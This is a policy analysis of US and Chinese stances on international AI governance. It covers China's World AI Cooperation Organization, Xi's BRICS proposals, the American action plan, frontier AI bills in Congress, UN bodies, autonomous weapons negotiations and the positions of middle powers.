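Judged by what they have been willing to give up, neither the United States nor China has yet shown much support for strong international rules on AI. Neither has accepted a rule that would slow its own AI developers, and both have objected to rules they did not write. Signing a declaration on safe AI is weaker evidence of support than letting outsiders inspect a country's own companies, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing.

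### China's new organization

On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, covering subjects from safety to data centers, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, China had mostly spread its influence by exporting equipment, such as Huawei's networks, and now also wanted to shape the rules. Xi promoted WAICO at a meeting of Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, two days after his truce with Trump.

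On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Twelve were Asian, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and ten were African, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The others were Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 signatories by November, when China became the first member to ratify. The organization was not yet fully operational at that point.

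The founders of the China-led AI group included no member of the G7 or the European Union, and India also stayed out. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, notes that only four founders appear in the top 30 of a British ranking of AI capacity. China is second, Malaysia 24th, Brazil 25th and Russia 29th. Even if every member except China agreed on limits for frontier models, those limits would cover hardly any frontier developers.

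Countries could sign without breaking with the United States. Even Venezuela signed, six months after American forces seized its president. The US government either could not stop it or, more likely, did not think it worth stopping.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) appears to have weak powers. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither account mentions inspections, limits on models or penalties. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global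 South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, predicts that WAICO will become "an active regulatory body", but none of the listed functions would let it regulate a company.

If the organization's members adopt technical standards that suit Chinese products, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. Basu expects Beijing to use the organization to agree on positions with other members before taking them to the United Nations. Basu sees this as a way to spread a model of AI governance that puts state control ahead of individual rights, but adds that the United States once shaped the rules of the internet to suit its own values and companies. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. Many did two months later, but they may have wanted training and technology more than Chinese ideas about the state.

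In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given the day after the signing, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. That is enough to help a small ministry but not to create an AI industry.

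He also said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving their measures against losing control of it. But he proposed no limit on how capable AI may become and no way for one country to check another. Most pointedly, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing describes American export controls. Werbach notes that at home, China reviews public chatbots before licensing them and requires companies to register some algorithms. It has not offered to let foreigners join those reviews.

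### The offer to BRICS

In September 2026, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi presented five proposals for cooperation. Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, lists them:

- an open-source AI community, with joint work on language models and specialized training
- a partnership among special economic zones
- a cloud platform for digital skills and industry
- help in building smart factories and setting standards for them
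- an alliance to train engineers and recognize their qualifications across borders

China would lead the AI project itself, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). All five proposals offer other countries something, and none would restrict what AI developers may do. They are a form of goods substitution because they would give BRICS members another source of models, factories and training.

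Beijing controls whether the models it offers BRICS members stay open, which weakens the offer. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* that China was considering restrictions on its own models at the time. There could be good safety reasons for this, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But restrictions would also show BRICS members that they had come to rely on a decision made in Beijing.

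### The American course

Three days before Li Qiang spoke in Shanghai, the White House published its own AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The Biden administration had tried to stay ahead of China while promoting safety rules and voluntary commitments abroad. Werbach argues that the Trump administration treats AI as a race that will end, which makes most other goals secondary. The administration narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and whether AI does what its makers intend, areas where failures could threaten national security.

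Basu finds that the plan contains few diplomatic proposals beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In February 2025, the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration on AI, which China signed. Early in 2026, it left two groups that worked on human rights online and on helping poorer countries with cybersecurity. At a summit in New Delhi that February, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the models and services that run on them. The United States did join China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the summit's voluntary and very general declaration.

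The administration tries to spread American standards mainly through sales, such as the export packages it began organizing in 2025, and rarely through treaties. A ministry that builds its services on American chips and models will tend to adopt American technical practices too. Training can have a similar effect. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes young people in Burkina Faso learning AI skills in an American-sponsored program, while in Suzhou, trainees from Indonesia and Laos study industrial automation and the Chinese view of AI. Smaller countries may benefit from having both offers, whichever they prefer.

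The United States imposes binding rules on AI but rejects rules that other governments could enforce against it. Its chip controls, which now extend to some foreign data centers, are probably the strictest AI rules with international reach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

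Trump's position had softened a little by the fall of 2026. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

If Trump's condition is sincere, having China as a close rival is keeping the American government from restraining American AI companies. That would constrain the United States, but not in the way that most supporters of a counterweight hope. It is hard to be sure, because the administration also has an objection to regulation that would apply even if China had no AI industry. At a UN meeting in July 2026, it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to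 establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much they could slow American developers, so the argument about falling behind China applies more to some than to others.

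Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and would probably cause little delay unless the regulator blocked a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If each review took a month and American models were seven months ahead of Chinese ones, the public lead would shrink to six months. It would not shrink further with each release, provided companies kept working on the next model during the review. If reviews took six months, the lead would shrink to one month.

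The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Unlike a review, a limit on growth reduces the American lead over China while the limit is in force, unless Chinese companies slow down too. Supporters of such a limit therefore have the strongest reason to want a matching commitment from China. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, leaving time to seek that commitment.

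Chinese companies do face rules, including the chatbot reviews, although opponents of regulation sometimes argue as if they faced none. But those reviews largely cover political content, and a model can pass them and still be dangerous. A better reply for supporters is that an American company's unsafe model would harm Americans whether or not a Chinese one was close behind.

Congress has found it easier to restrict China than American developers. The chip bills were due to go into the annual defense bill, while the frontier AI proposals had no comparable bill to carry them. This suggests rivalry with China is a more popular reason to legislate than AI safety. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the chip bills extend existing controls, and designing a new regulator takes longer.

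### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. Werbach describes this as a commitment that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Each country gave up little, since neither had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the agreement has no inspections. Still, it sets a public standard that either government would be embarrassed to break.

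In 2024 American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva, which produced no joint statement. The two countries also co-sponsored each other's nonbinding UN resolutions on AI that year. China supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and the United States supported a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop their own AI.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 gave the United States and China a chance to go further. Two months later, the two governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks of his presidency, according to The Next Web. They did not yet have a working channel on AI risks, though the summit may have helped prepare for an agreement.

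In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls for talks on safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication. Werbach adds common testing methods and ways to trace which open model an attacker has used. He also notes that the main obstacle is that many dangerous uses of AI are valuable to armies and spies. Each government would like to be safe from AI-designed cyberattacks but is unlikely to give up its own ability to launch them.

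Werbach thinks cooperation between the United States and China could work against regulation. Both governments use facial recognition and other AI in law enforcement, while the European Union bans several such uses, so the two rivals might jointly resist international limits on government surveillance. Such an agreement would not benefit citizens worried about state power, and a balance of power between the two countries would do nothing to prevent it.

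### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policies, and military uses are outside its scope. Despite these limits, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them 117 to 2.

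China voted with the majority, and it presents itself as the UN's defender. It has a practical reason to, since each country has one vote in the General Assembly and China has many friends there. China and Zambia lead a group on AI training and skills that Basu says includes 80 countries and UN bodies. China's support for the panel is weak evidence that it would accept rules, because the panel cannot tell it what to do.

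At the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, the United States and China disagreed about the purpose of governance. The United States warned against heavy regulation, while China promoted its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. These positions were compatible, and neither country was asking for binding limits on the most advanced systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference the following week that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But he cannot force those countries to accept a rule, and the companies answer mainly to their own governments.

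### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a harder test because all the major military powers may want them. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

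China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined the term so narrowly that a ban would prohibit very little. By its definition, such a weapon must be lethal, operate with no human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways its makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the ban would still allow a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch.

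In the General Assembly, China has mostly avoided taking sides. It abstained in December 2023, when 152 countries, including the United States, supported a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons and Russia voted against it. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar one, and China abstained again.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and rival powers can stop a treaty without coordinating. Suppose China would accept a binding treaty only if the United States did, and the United States refuses because it expects Russia to cheat. Each can point to another's refusal, and the talks produce nothing. The consensus rule also makes it harder to tell what governments want, because China doesn't have to reveal whether it would sign as long as the United States and Russia object openly.

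A separate series of conferences on military AI shows that support can fall as commitments become more specific. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed one that followed in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

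Smaller states could negotiate treaties without the great powers. In 1997 a group led by Canada and Norway moved talks on land mines out of a forum that required consensus and completed a treaty within about a year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use less respectable, but at first it would mostly bind countries that weren't building the best ones. Frontier AI would be even harder to govern this way, since nearly all of it comes from two countries.

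### Middle powers, rules and a seat at the table

Most middle powers have avoided choosing between the American and Chinese groups. Besides WAICO, they can join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and semiconductor supply chains that began in December 2025 and has 24 members. Many also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an older group that includes the United States and now works through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The last column draws on the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and the other two columns draw on Starr and the Singaporean government.

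| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | Global Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Founder | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Founder | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Founder | Yes | No |
| Senegal | Founder | No | Yes |
| Serbia | Founder | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Invited | Yes | Yes |

Indonesia's economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Singapore has hedged even more carefully. In September 2026, its ministry for digital development confirmed to parliament that China had invited Singapore to join WAICO and that Singapore was still considering the invitation (MDDI, 2026). The minister added that comparing individual groups was less useful than looking at Singapore's overall relations with each partner.

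India has not joined WAICO, although it hosted the BRICS summit at which Xi made his AI offer. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns may explain India's absence and warns that the country could lose influence over future rules. That risk seems modest while WAICO cannot make binding rules. Joining would also have given China, India's main regional rival, a diplomatic success.

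Some middle powers want an alternative to both the United States and China. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). European countries have gone further by creating legal rules. The European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell there, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. But the treaty leaves out national defense, and the American signature dates from the Biden administration.

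Countries that welcome a Chinese counterweight have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. Indonesian officials speak of "equitable technology transfer". Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hopes membership in WAICO will help promote Russian AI abroad. These are reasonable national interests, but neither is a demand for strict rules. Joining WAICO also does not show that a government wants to restrain Washington, because a government can want training from China without caring about the balance of power.

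In the debate over autonomous weapons, some of the same governments have supported strong rules when they saw a danger to themselves. In 2020 Human Rights Watch listed 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including China, which it counted for its partial support. Six of WAICO's other 28 founders were on the list: Algeria, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Venezuela. That is 21 percent of them, compared with about 14 percent of all other countries. The difference is too small to mean much with so few countries, but it is not evidence that China's partners are unusually hostile to binding limits.

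Local rivalries may matter more than attitudes toward the United States. A country is more likely to want a ban on a weapon that it can't build but its neighbor can. Pakistan, which faces a larger and richer India, was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013. India voted against the 2023 UN resolution on these weapons, alongside Russia.

By that reasoning, countries without frontier developers should favor strict limits on frontier models, since they would share the danger of an accident but have no leading company to lose. Many may hesitate because they depend on open-weight models, which strict rules could make scarcer. The European Union already requires the most powerful models to meet extra safety duties, even if their weights are open. Governments that joined WAICO for cheap and open AI would find a similar worldwide rule much harder to accept, especially if it stopped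 companies from publishing their best models.
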